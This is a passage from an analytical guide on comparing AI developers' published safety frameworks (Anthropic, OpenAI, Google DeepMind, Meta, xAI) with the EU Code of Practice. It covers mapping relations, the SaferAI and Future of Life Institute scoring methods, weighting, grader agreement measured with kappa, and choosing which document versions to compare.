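| Company | Entry in the table, shortened | Relation and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide according to whether risks and safeguards are acceptable under the company's safety levels | Subset: the same test, for fewer risks |
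| OpenAI | An advisory group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient for deployment; leadership can approve or reject its advice | Intersecting: a similar test, but the result does not bind leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Governance bodies approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | Not related: the entry sets no condition for proceeding |
| Meta | Leadership approves release, asks for more tests or halts release, guided by risk thresholds | Intersecting: a different trigger, and "guided by" is weaker than "only if" |
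| xAI | Benchmark thresholds and restricted access control deployment, but expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies | Intersecting, and possibly contrary |

Anthropic's entry is the closest to the Code, but its safety levels do not cover all four specified risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic's policy centred on CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, with cyber operations still under evaluation and persuasion left out. Stelling and colleagues quote another clause from the same policy, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. If the analyst added this clause, the label would change to "intersecting", because the clause gives the company another way to proceed that the Measure does not mention.

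OpenAI's entry does not establish what happens if the advisers find the safeguards insufficient. SaferAI's study quotes another sentence from the policy, under which leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". This does not in itself depart from the Code, since someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the quoted text does not require leadership to apply criteria set in advance, as Measures 4.1 and 4.2 together do.

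DeepMind's "not related" rating applies only to the entry, not to the company's whole policy. The entry comes from version 2.0, although it appears in a column for version 3.0. In version 3.0, DeepMind does address when it may proceed, and it allows itself to justify deployment on the grounds that a model adds little risk relative to competitors' models. An analyst working from that passage would probably choose "intersecting".

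The xAI row is the hardest to label. The Institute quotes xAI's clause on benefits but omits its opening and the example that follows. xAI wrote that it is "conceivable" that benefits could outweigh a benchmark's risks for a particular type of release. Its example is a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use, which xAI might release to certain trusted parties if doing so would help defenders more than attackers or otherwise reduce the number of catastrophic events.

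The example may well be compatible with Measure 4.2. A bad benchmark result does not by itself make a risk unacceptable, and the Measure lists restricted release among the possible responses. If giving the model to defenders lowers the overall risk, a company could reasonably find that risk acceptable. But xAI did not limit the general clause to benefits of this kind, and it could also cover commercial or scientific ones. Neither Measure 4.1 nor Measure 4.2 provides for trading those off against an unacceptable risk, so the clause contradicts the Code if it is read that broadly. The label "Intersecting, possibly contrary" is untidy, but choosing only one reading would hide the ambiguity.

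A later version of the policy illustrates the difference between matching words and matching meaning. xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of June 2026 (xAI, 2026) repeats the Measure's opening rule almost exactly, replacing "Signatories" with "xAI" and dropping the reference to Measure 4.1. That section has no clause on benefits.

This clause's wording is as close to the Measure's as a policy is likely to get, but the match in meaning is less certain because "acceptable" depends on criteria the company sets elsewhere. xAI's public document mentions risk tiers but does not set them out, so a reader cannot tell which results would stop a release.

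xAI's text matches the second paragraph of the Measure less closely. xAI still promises to take appropriate measures before proceeding, but the Code lists steps that companies "will" take, while xAI lists steps it "may" take. xAI's list includes restricting access and doing another round of assessment, but omits withholding a model from the market, withdrawing it and recalling it. An analyst who searched for the Code's phrases would find a nearly perfect match in the opening rule and could easily miss these differences.

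### Matching through shared headings

The Future of Life Institute arranged its table by risk-management headings such as "Decision Making", "Advisory and Challenge" and "Audit", rather than by the Code's Commitments, and listed Measures from the Code beside them. The nine headings in the Institute's two tables on risk identification and governance are very similar to those in SaferAI's study and appear in the same order. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They noted that the criteria resemble parts of the Code, but left a mapping between the two to future work.

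Comparing twelve policies directly with three sets of rules takes 36 comparisons, whereas linking all fifteen documents to one list of headings takes 15. Whether a policy and a rule linked to the same heading are also linked to each other depends on the kinds of link involved.

| Policy passage to heading | Heading to Measure | What follows for passage and Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as between heading and Measure |
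| Subset | Subset | The passage is a subset of the Measure |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersecting | Intersecting | Nothing |

The third row is the usual situation because headings are broad. A passage and a Measure can both belong entirely under "Decision Making" and have nothing else in common. For example, Google DeepMind's entry is about approving a response plan, while Measure 4.2 is about deciding whether to proceed with a model. Both are correctly linked to the heading, but they are not related to each other. Even the first two rows of the table hold only if both links have the same basis, such as meaning. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that, in supportive mappings, the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C.

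Headings can also separate passages that the Code treats together. SaferAI's study has a governance criterion for how a company decides whether to go ahead, and a risk analysis criterion for whether it will halt development when its safeguards are inadequate. Measure 4.2 concerns both. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its highest capability threshold is directly relevant to the Measure, but it is missing from the study's "Decision Making" entry for OpenAI.

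The choice of heading can change how a company looks. SaferAI gave six companies 75 per cent for their decision protocols, which fall under governance, but no company more than 50 per cent for its commitment to halt. xAI was among the two lowest on decision protocols, with 10 per cent, and among the four highest on the commitment to halt, with 50 per cent. An analyst who judged Measure 4.2 by the governance heading alone would conclude that most of these companies were doing well and xAI badly. Using the other heading would make the six look worse and xAI better.

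Shared headings are a quick way to find passages that might be relevant, but the analyst then has to compare each passage with the Measure directly. The analyst should also search under neighbouring headings before recording that a company's policy has no matching clause.

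## Grading partial matches and adding up the grades

Comparing each passage directly with the Code produces a long table in which many rows are partial matches. Most readers want a shorter summary of how close each match is and how the policy did overall. Three published comparisons of safety policies handle this in different ways. METR prints the passages and mostly leaves the grading to the reader. SaferAI gives each policy 65 percentage scores and combines them in a weighted average. The Future of Life Institute averages letter grades from a panel of experts. None of them grades companies against the Code, but an analyst who wants to do so can borrow from all three.

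### Excerpts without grades

METR's *Common Elements* does not score the excerpts, so readers can judge them by their own standards, however strict. But with twelve companies and nine topics, there could be up to 108 sets of excerpts to read, and two readers may form different impressions of them.

METR's one shortcut is a table showing which policies contain each of the nine elements. It has only two grades, present and absent, and the standard for "present" is low. All twelve policies count as having accountability measures because METR looks for intentions to set up oversight. SaferAI scored the same twelve companies on governance using more demanding questions, such as whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, and the median score was 20 per cent. Both results can be right, but METR's gives a far more reassuring impression.

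### SaferAI's scale

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria using a seven-level scale, which makes 780 judgements. For each judgement, they give the score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

| Score | Meaning, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned at all |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
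| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed excellently and in comprehensive detail |
| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at both ends of the scale because the team thought that telling a missing measure from one that is barely mentioned takes more precision than separating two middling policies. That distinction is still hard to make. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and gave no details. Stelling and colleagues gave it 0 per cent for its measures against model theft, although a bare mention would seem to earn 10 per cent on their scale. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies whose policies cover this subject.

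Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary language because they think a framework should settle a company's practices before a risk appears, so that regulators and the public can examine them. For some criteria, they let third-party audits make up for loose wording, because an auditor can check what the company does.

A single score for both how much a policy covers and how firmly it commits the developer can hide what is wrong with the policy. G42 and OpenAI each score 50 per cent for how precisely they define their safeguards against misuse. G42 defined its safeguards in detail for three of its four capability levels but left out the fourth. OpenAI described "potential safeguards" in some detail but did not explicitly commit to them.

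A comparison with the Code should therefore have two columns. The first shows how much of the requirement unit a clause covers, using the set relations described earlier. The second shows how firmly the company commits itself, using the policy's own verb. If the first column often contains entries like "three of the four risks", the analyst should split the unit.

SaferAI's treatment of alternative routes is easier to copy. The score for safeguards against misuse normally depends 60 per cent on how precisely the company defines them and 40 per cent on its proof that they are sufficient. If the company scores higher for having outsiders verify the safeguards, that score replaces the average, so a company could publish few details and still get full marks. The rule didn't change any company's score. No company scored more than 25 per cent for outside verification, and the two that reached 25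 already had averages of 30 and 40. An analyst can do the same where the Code permits alternatives, as Measure 6.2 does for security techniques, by grading only the route the company chose.

### How the weights work

Stelling and colleagues divide their criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension contains weighted groups of criteria, and each criterion has a weight within its group. A criterion's share of the total is its own weight multiplied by the weights of its group and dimension.

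| Criterion | Weights multiplied | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks known from the literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| Halts development if safeguards are inadequate | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| Has a board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Reports publicly on its risks | 25% × 5% × 33% | 0.4% |

If one of the four companies that scored 50 per cent on halting development deleted its commitment, its total would fall by only about 1.6 points out of 100. Someone who thinks the promise to stop is the whole purpose of a safety framework would find that far too small. But a single criterion will have little effect on any average of 65 criteria unless it gets a very large weight.

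The totals run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The order at the top depends on the weights. OpenAI is one point behind Anthropic because Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance. If governance counted for 10 per cent of the total and the other dimensions for 30 per cent each, OpenAI would lead by 33 per cent to 31. The weights reflect the team's view of what matters most in managing risk, but they are public, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the totals.

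### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculate what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve has on each criterion. They call this the peer ceiling. To compute it, they take the highest score on every criterion, whichever company achieved it, and combine these scores with the usual weights. For risk identification, the sum looks like this:

| Group of criteria | Weight | Score built from the highest marks | Contribution |
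|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 63% | 25 |
| Unknown risks | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 49% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 47% |

No company has a policy like this. The 49 per cent for risk modelling combines, among other scores, Meta's 50 per cent for its method and Cohere's 75 per cent for prioritising severe and probable risks, although Cohere has the lowest total of any company. The highest score any company received for risk identification is OpenAI's 32 per cent. The ceilings for the other dimensions are 28 per cent for risk analysis, 54 per cent for treatment and 75 per cent for governance, and the four ceilings average 51 per cent.

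Because the ceiling is almost three times the median, Stelling and colleagues conclude that much stronger policies are feasible. This is a good argument for any one criterion, since a company that calls a commitment impractical has to explain why a competitor has already made it. The total of 51 per cent is weaker evidence because, for 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers. The study acknowledges that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

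Grading errors also tend to make the ceiling too high, even if they cancel out in the average. Suppose several companies deserve 50 per cent on a criterion, but the graders score some a step too high and others a step too low. The ceiling is the highest of the twelve scores, so it will probably be one of those that are too high. Adding more companies can only raise the ceiling or leave it unchanged.

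An analyst working with the Code could calculate a similar figure, the share of requirement units that at least one company fully meets. This would show which duties companies already know how to write into a policy, but it would not establish "best practice" in the Code's sense, since one company's policy doesn't show what providers generally accept. Stelling and colleagues make the same distinction about their own "leading practices".

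### Why 34 per cent is not a compliance rate

Stelling and colleagues did not map their criteria to the Code, and they describe the criteria as an aspirational standard. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore does not mean that its policy meets 34 per cent of the Code.

Some of SaferAI's criteria go beyond the Code. To meet two of them, a company must attach probabilities to the maximum risk it will accept, but estimates of risk are optional in the tiers that Measure 4.1 requires. These two criteria make up almost 5 per cent of the total, and nine of the twelve companies score zero on both. But SaferAI has no criterion for the five-day deadline in Measure 1.4. A company could therefore comply with the whole Code and still score well below 100 per cent, or score highly and miss a duty that SaferAI doesn't check.

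A different standard can produce very different percentages. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) in Cambridge scored companies against a list of best-practice policies and gave Anthropic 82 per cent and Amazon 58 per cent. SaferAI gave them 34 and 18 per cent. The two projects graded different documents, so the standard may not explain the whole gap. Both put Anthropic well ahead of Amazon, which is probably the safest conclusion to draw from either.

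Readers can also mistake the percentages for a measure of what companies do, although the scores are for documents. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier round of SaferAI's scores, said 100 per cent meant that a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion. SaferAI's own scale encourages this reading because it describes implementation at the top score as "exemplary".

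### A panel with its own weights

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains, one of which is their published safety frameworks. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts, including machine learning professors and governance specialists, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains within their expertise. The grading sheets describe what each letter means, to discourage the experts from simply ranking the companies, but each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator.

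The Institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Four companies without a framework received a D- or an F.

In this domain, the reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but assigned their own grades. The Future of Life Institute says the Measures listed in its tables are context, not a rubric, so Anthropic's B-, like its 34 per cent, is not a compliance grade.

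An expert panellist can base a grade mainly on an issue that would barely change the score on a fixed checklist. Reviewers objected strongly that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause, and one thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Under SaferAI's weights, deleting such a promise would lower a company's score by 1.6 points.

The drawback is that readers cannot reconstruct the result. Two reviewers might agree on every fact about a company, and both give it an A for identifying risks and an F for governance, but weight those grades differently. One puts 80 per cent of the weight on identifying risks and gets 3.2, about a B. The other puts 80 per cent on governance and gets 0.8, about a D-. The average is 2.0, a C, which makes the company's policy look mediocre even though neither reviewer thinks it is.

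Reviewers may also give credit for things outside the domain. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all lack a published framework, but DeepSeek got an F while the other two got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. That credit may be fair to the companies, but it is poorly suited to a comparison of texts.

Letter grades make small differences look larger. OpenAI's overall average is 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ at one point in its text.

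### Four totals from the same grades

An analyst who has graded five requirement units of the Code at 100, 100, 50, 25 and 0 per cent can add up the grades in at least four ways.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 275 ÷ 5 | 55% |
| Units at least touched | 4 of 5 above zero | 80% |
| Units fully met | 2 of 5 at 100 | 40% |
| Every unit required | 3 of 5 below 100 | Fail |

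For a legal duty, the analyst should require every unit that applies to the company, because the Code's duties are cumulative. A company that protects its model well against theft must still report serious incidents. Averaging the grades would let good protection make up for missing reports, which the Code doesn't allow. The 55 per cent in the table has no legal meaning, because the Code sets no pass mark of 50 or 60 per cent.

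Almost every policy will fall short somewhere under this rule, and a missing sentence will count the same as a missing chapter. The analyst should therefore publish more than the word "fail". Reporting the share of units fully met, and listing what each of the other units lacks, shows a company or regulator what needs to be fixed. The analyst should still not go back to averaging the grades. Where the Code allows for proportionality, with words such as "appropriate", the analyst should already have taken this into account in grading the unit, so averaging would give the company the same allowance twice.

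When a pass requires every unit, a single mistake in the list of units can also turn a pass into a fail. The analyst might have treated an example as a requirement, or included a conditional duty whose condition isn't met. The same mistake would barely change an average over a hundred units.

The average is more useful for tracking progress because it responds to partial improvements. If the company improves its fourth unit from 25 to 75 per cent, the average rises from 55 to 65 per cent and the other results don't change. But the average can also hide a weaker match. Suppose that, from the original grades, the company weakens one of its full matches to 50 per cent and adds a passage worth 50 per cent on the unit it had ignored. The average stays at 55 per cent, while the share of units touched rises from 80 to 100 per cent and the share fully met falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

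An analyst who tracks progress should therefore publish each unit's grade alongside the average, and keep the units and weights the same from year to year. Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed for this reason. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable, but its panel has gained a member since the previous edition and reviewers are free to change their weights, so a company's grade could change even if the company did nothing differently.

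The share of units touched helps find subjects that a policy omits. But it is the worst of the four as a headline figure, because a company can raise it by adding one vague sentence per subject.

Averaging also has the weakness of treating grades as quantities. If one company gets 25 per cent ("partly addressed") on each of two units, and another gets 50 per cent ("moderately addressed") on one and 0 on the other, both average 25 per cent. But SaferAI could just as well have spaced its seven grades evenly, which would raise "partly addressed" to 33 per cent and leave "moderately addressed" at 50. The first company would then lead by 33 per cent to 25, even though neither company's grades had changed. Counting the units at each grade avoids this problem.

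### Would another grader agree?

Having a second person grade the same texts without seeing the first grades can show how much the results depend on the grader. For example, graders A and B could each mark the same 20 units as met or not met.

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **A: not met** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A and B agree on 14 of the 20 units, or 70 per cent, but they would agree on some units by chance. A marks 60 per cent of the units as met and B marks 50 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "met" for 30 per cent of the units (0.6 × 0.5) and "not met" for 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5), so they would agree on 50 per cent by chance alone.

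Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance matters a great deal when most policies lack most of what the graders are looking for. Suppose A and B each mark only two of the 20 units as met, but not the same two. They agree on the 16 units that both mark as unmet, which is 80 per cent. The agreement expected by chance is 82 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero.

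For a scale with several steps, analysts can use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 0 and 100 per cent more than one between 50 and 75.

Neither SaferAI nor the Institute reports kappa or any similar figure in describing its method. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent across companies. But the reviewers were checking existing scores, so the process did not produce two independent sets to compare.

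Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable graders might disagree, especially where a policy is ambiguous. A single disagreement can change a ranking. The criterion for covering known risks makes up 5 per cent of the total, so raising one company's grade on it from 50 to 75 per cent adds 1.25 points, more than the reported gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. An independent second opinion would be most valuable for G42, which came third with 24 per cent, because SaferAI helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

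The Future of Life Institute has several experts grade the same companies on the same evidence, so it could measure how closely they agree. It keeps the individual grades confidential, but it could publish an agreement figure for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

SaferAI publishes its quotations, so an outsider could regrade a sample of the 780 judgements without seeing the original scores, then calculate kappa. This would test the grading but not the search for relevant passages, because SaferAI's grader chose the quotations. To test both, the outsider would have to start from the full policies.

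METR's table of elements can be roughly compared with SaferAI's scores if any score above zero counts as "present". The two projects agree for all twelve companies on whether the policy commits to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, so kappa is 1. METR finds a statement of how often the company must test in nine policies, and SaferAI finds one in only six of those nine. The projects therefore agree on nine of the twelve companies, and since chance agreement is 50 per cent, kappa is 0.5.

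The difference is probably in the definitions. METR counts statements about when testing happens, such as before deployment, while SaferAI looks for a regular schedule. If two graders working on the Code get a low kappa, they should check the rows where they differ for a similar cause. If their own description of a unit is ambiguous, they can rewrite it and both grade it again. The table should show both grades, and the reading behind each, when the Code itself is ambiguous, because agreeing on one grade would hide the ambiguity.

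## Choosing which documents and versions to compare

Before grading, the analyst has to decide which documents count and which version of each to use. Otherwise, two graders who use the same units and scale can still disagree because they have read different documents. A large developer may have a safety framework, a second framework written for regulators, research papers, survey answers, and a system card for each model (a report, published at release, on the model's tests and safeguards). It also revises some of these documents.

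### Frameworks alone, or everything public

For its first round of scores, in 2024, SaferAI read everything the companies had made public. Its later study, by Stelling and colleagues, covered only the companies' safety frameworks.

Their first reason is that a framework formally commits a company to keep doing something, while a system card or a paper may only record what the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model without a fixed list of targets) in 2022. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. The second reason is that counting other documents would unfairly favour large companies, which publish more and so have more chances to earn credit. The third is that system cards are hard to score consistently because they vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

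The choice of documents can change which developer scores higher. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts evidence from outside the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta has more of these on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while other raters also credit safety research and system cards.

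SaferAI's reasons are sound for a study of commitments, but they aren't sufficient for a comparison with the Code, which puts some of the required content in the Model Report. That report goes to the AI Office, so the closest public substitute is usually the system card. OpenAI, for instance, records its assessments in a Model Report and publishes details of them in system cards or other reports at launch.

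A reader who looks only at a developer's framework can miss reasoning published elsewhere. The imaginary developer in METR's August 2025 example framework explains in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one, so a reader with only the framework would find no reasons. In SaferAI's study, nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for justifying the risks they left out, and some of them may have given their reasons in other documents.

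Including every kind of document in a comparison gives readers useful information, but they then have to separate what the frameworks commit the companies to from everything else. The Future of Life Institute's governance table draws on the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as well as the companies' frameworks, and Meta's column includes a letter from Mark Zuckerberg about open-source releases. Z.ai has no public framework, but its column describes the size of its safety team and a written policy on notifying regulators.

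Company answers need particular care because they cover only what was asked. In a survey for its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies to base their answers on the protections available to current full-time employees, unless a question specifically asked about other people. An accurate answer about whistleblowing might therefore not cover contractors.

It is better to decide which documents to admit unit by unit than once for the whole comparison.

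| Document | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Units on the general approach, such as tiers and responsibilities | How the company assessed a particular model |
| System card | Model Report units, for the model it covers | Whether the company will do the same for its next model |
| Research paper | That the company used a method at a given time | Whether it still does |
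| Survey answer | Internal processes that the company has not published | Anything outside the question, and whether the answer is a commitment |

This addresses most of SaferAI's concerns, because a system card can no longer raise the grade for a promise that belongs in the Framework. Companies that publish more still have an advantage. The analyst can limit it by looking for the same kinds of document from every company and entering "no system card found" rather than "no match" where there is none.

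### Developers with two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an older safety policy and a newer document written for regulators. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since 2023. In December 2025, it added a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act "and other regulatory requirements", and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy.

Anthropic did not name the Code in that announcement. But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, reproduces the compliance framework's changelog, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk categories". A comparison with the Code should therefore probably start from the compliance framework. Stelling and colleagues used the RSP instead because they found it more comprehensive. This makes sense for a study of risk management in general, but less sense for a comparison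 with a regulation that the compliance framework is meant to address.

The two documents differ on Measure 4.1, which requires tiers for all four specified systemic risks. The table uses Anthropic's descriptions of both documents from its Transparency Hub in July 2026.

| Specified systemic risk | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Chemical and biological weapons only | All four kinds of threat |
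| Loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Sabotage and loss of control |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Included |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Included |

An analyst who read only Anthropic's RSP would report a partial match, with two of the four risks missing, while one who read its compliance framework might report a full match for the same month. The second analyst would still need the framework's full text to check that each tier is measurable and that at least one lies beyond the current models, because descriptions of it show only which subjects it covers.

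The version's date also affects the comparison. In December 2025, Anthropic did not list harmful manipulation among the risks in its new framework. According to the changelog, it introduced "nascent risk tiers" for manipulation on 2 March 2026. An analyst would therefore have found no match for this risk in January 2026, but at least a partial one in April. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had to use the RSP for its row on Measure 4.1 because it published its table before the compliance framework existed.

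OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both the Code and the Californian law, and the headings follow the Code's sequence, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. But the framework cites no numbered Measure, and its only precise reference is to Appendix 2.2, on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The analyst therefore has to link every passage to a Measure, much as with the older policies.

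A framework written to comply with two laws also contains material that has nothing to do with the Code. OpenAI counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft when done by a human, which is wording from the Californian law. OpenAI also commits to publishing material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. This meets California's deadline but not the five-day deadline in Measure 1.4. Zhu points out that Anthropic's compliance framework contains the same 30-day commitment.

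For OpenAI, the choice of document changes the result on Measure 4.2, which allows a company to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Its older Preparedness Framework received the label "intersecting" because leadership could reject its advisers' view that safeguards were insufficient. In the newer document, OpenAI rules out deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, unless further mitigations reduce them enough. This is much closer to the Measure, but the best label is probably "subset", because OpenAI expressly rules out only deployment, while the Measure also covers development and use.

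The newer document gives less detail on who oversees risk. It names the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, OpenAI's provider in the EU, as responsible for oversight for EU purposes, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more. An analyst should read that appendix too, because OpenAI has made it part of its answer. But the older policy gives oversight to a Safety and Security Committee elsewhere in the group. The Irish board does not automatically have that committee's powers to reverse a decision, so an analyst cannot simply combine the two passages.

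OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presents the company's two frameworks together, alongside system cards and outside testing, as work in support of the Code. Reading the frameworks together is fair as long as they are consistent. However, an analyst may pick the stronger passage for each row of the comparison, which gives a company with two frameworks an advantage over a company with one. It is safer to start from the compliance document, follow its explicit references, and otherwise use the other policy only to note where it conflicts or goes further.

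### Policies written from the Code

A compliance document will usually match the Code better than an older policy does, but the analyst learns less from each match. For example, OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk matches the Code's almost word for word. METR's example framework has nearly the same sentence because METR also copied it from the Code, so the agreement between the three texts is only one piece of evidence.

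Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all companies have a working process for some duty, and that 90 per cent of those describe it in terms like the Code's. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the other companies would have used similar terms before the Code existed, and that 80 per cent do now that they can copy it. Before the Code, a match would have raised the probability that a company has the process from 50 to 75 per cent. Now it raises the probability only to 53 per cent. A match is still full evidence of what the policy covers, but it has become poor evidence that the company worked out the practice for itself.

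Older policies were not fully independent of the Code either. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its drafters drew on industry best practice and the experience of providers, so a policy from 2024 may match a Measure because the drafters had read that policy.

METR's example framework is the clearest case of a text written from the Code. METR warned that the document might not fully adhere to the Code, and noted in August 2025 that the mitigations it listed might not be sufficient for their risk tiers. In the November version, METR wrote that it did not believe the document was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company that adopted the example unchanged would match the Code's wording in many rows of a comparison table but, by METR's assessment, would not meet these two standards,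 which are among the Code's main requirements.

METR's example should not replace the Code as the reference text, even though its layout is convenient, because its CBRN tier covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR left out radiological weapons because it expected them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. OpenAI's upper CBRN tiers have a similar limit, and OpenAI describes its work on nuclear and radiological threats as continuing research. OpenAI's tiers would therefore fully match METR's example but arguably only partially match the Code, whose definition includes all four kinds of weapon.

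The same CBRN tier is circular in another way. To make it measurable, METR cited three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As a precaution, the developers had decided that these models might have reached a similar threshold. A new model with similar results on biological tests would presumably reach METR's tier too. A company that adopted this tier would be matching its competitors' decisions without separately analyzing where the danger begins.

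When a company bases its policy on the Code, the differences are often more informative than the matches. The Code normally requires an updated Model Report every six months for a company's most capable models, with three exceptions. OpenAI lists the same three in the same order, but words the first differently. The Code excuses an update if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable would therefore need an update under the Code, but not under OpenAI's wording of this exception. OpenAI closes part of this gap by promising an update if a model's use or integrations materially increase risk.

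Content that a company cannot copy from the Code is also informative. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to set trigger points for lighter evaluations and to justify them. METR suggested trigger points including every doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), and left a blank for the company's reasons. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run such evaluations, and that its trigger points may include the release of an updated model or grounds to think that a model's risks have materially changed. This uses the Code's vocabulary but provides almost none of the detail that the Code leaves to the company.

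An analyst can show this by adding a column that records whether each passage is copied from the Code, adapted from it, or original to the company. The key in METR's November version is a good model. The column should not affect the grade for coverage, since copying a requirement is a legitimate way to accept it.

### Drafts and replaced versions

The Code's Commitments and their numbering changed between versions. The third draft, from March 2025, has 16 Commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. Measure II.1.2 of the third draft covers criteria for acceptable risk, which are in Measure 4.1 of the final text. The final Measure 1.2 covers putting the Framework into practice. If a crosswalk cites "Measure 1.2" without a date, readers could look up the wrong duty.

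Some of the wording also changed. Under the draft's Commitment on risk acceptance, companies would use their assessment "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. A policy that promised exactly this would match the draft Commitment but fall short of the "only if" in the final Measure 4.2. METR's example also changed. In the summary of an earlier version, apparently the one based on the third draft, METR required independent verification for high-stakes decisions. In the August 2025 summary, independent assessment "may inform decisions". A company that modelled its policy on the earlier example would look stricter than one that used the later example.

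Developers' policies change faster than the Code. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but version 3.0 (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, after they had finished. They disclosed this, but their figure of 34 per cent still applies only to the older version. Zhu counted 86 material changes between the two versions, such as changes to a commitment's scope, its trigger or how binding it is. Zhu found that Anthropic had weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26.

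Some of those changes affect the rows discussed here. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to pause training a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place. The closest commitment Zhu found in version 3.0 applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. An analyst who used version 2.2 to label Anthropic's position on Measure 4.2 would have to redo that row.

Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to the compliance framework, without connecting the two in its announcement. The Future of Life Institute's "Audit" entry for Anthropic relies on commitments of this kind in version 2.2 of the RSP. An analyst who redid the entry using only version 3.0 could easily and wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped the commitments.

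The Institute's entries for Google DeepMind on decision-making, advisory functions and oversight all come from version 2.0 but appear under a heading for version 3.0. The Institute marks all three "[Version 2.0]", but anyone who relied on the heading would credit version 3.0 with passages that DeepMind may have changed or deleted. Zhu found 32 material changes between the two versions, 17 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Analysts should therefore check whether each passage is still in version 3.0, and either quote it from there or leave the entry empty.

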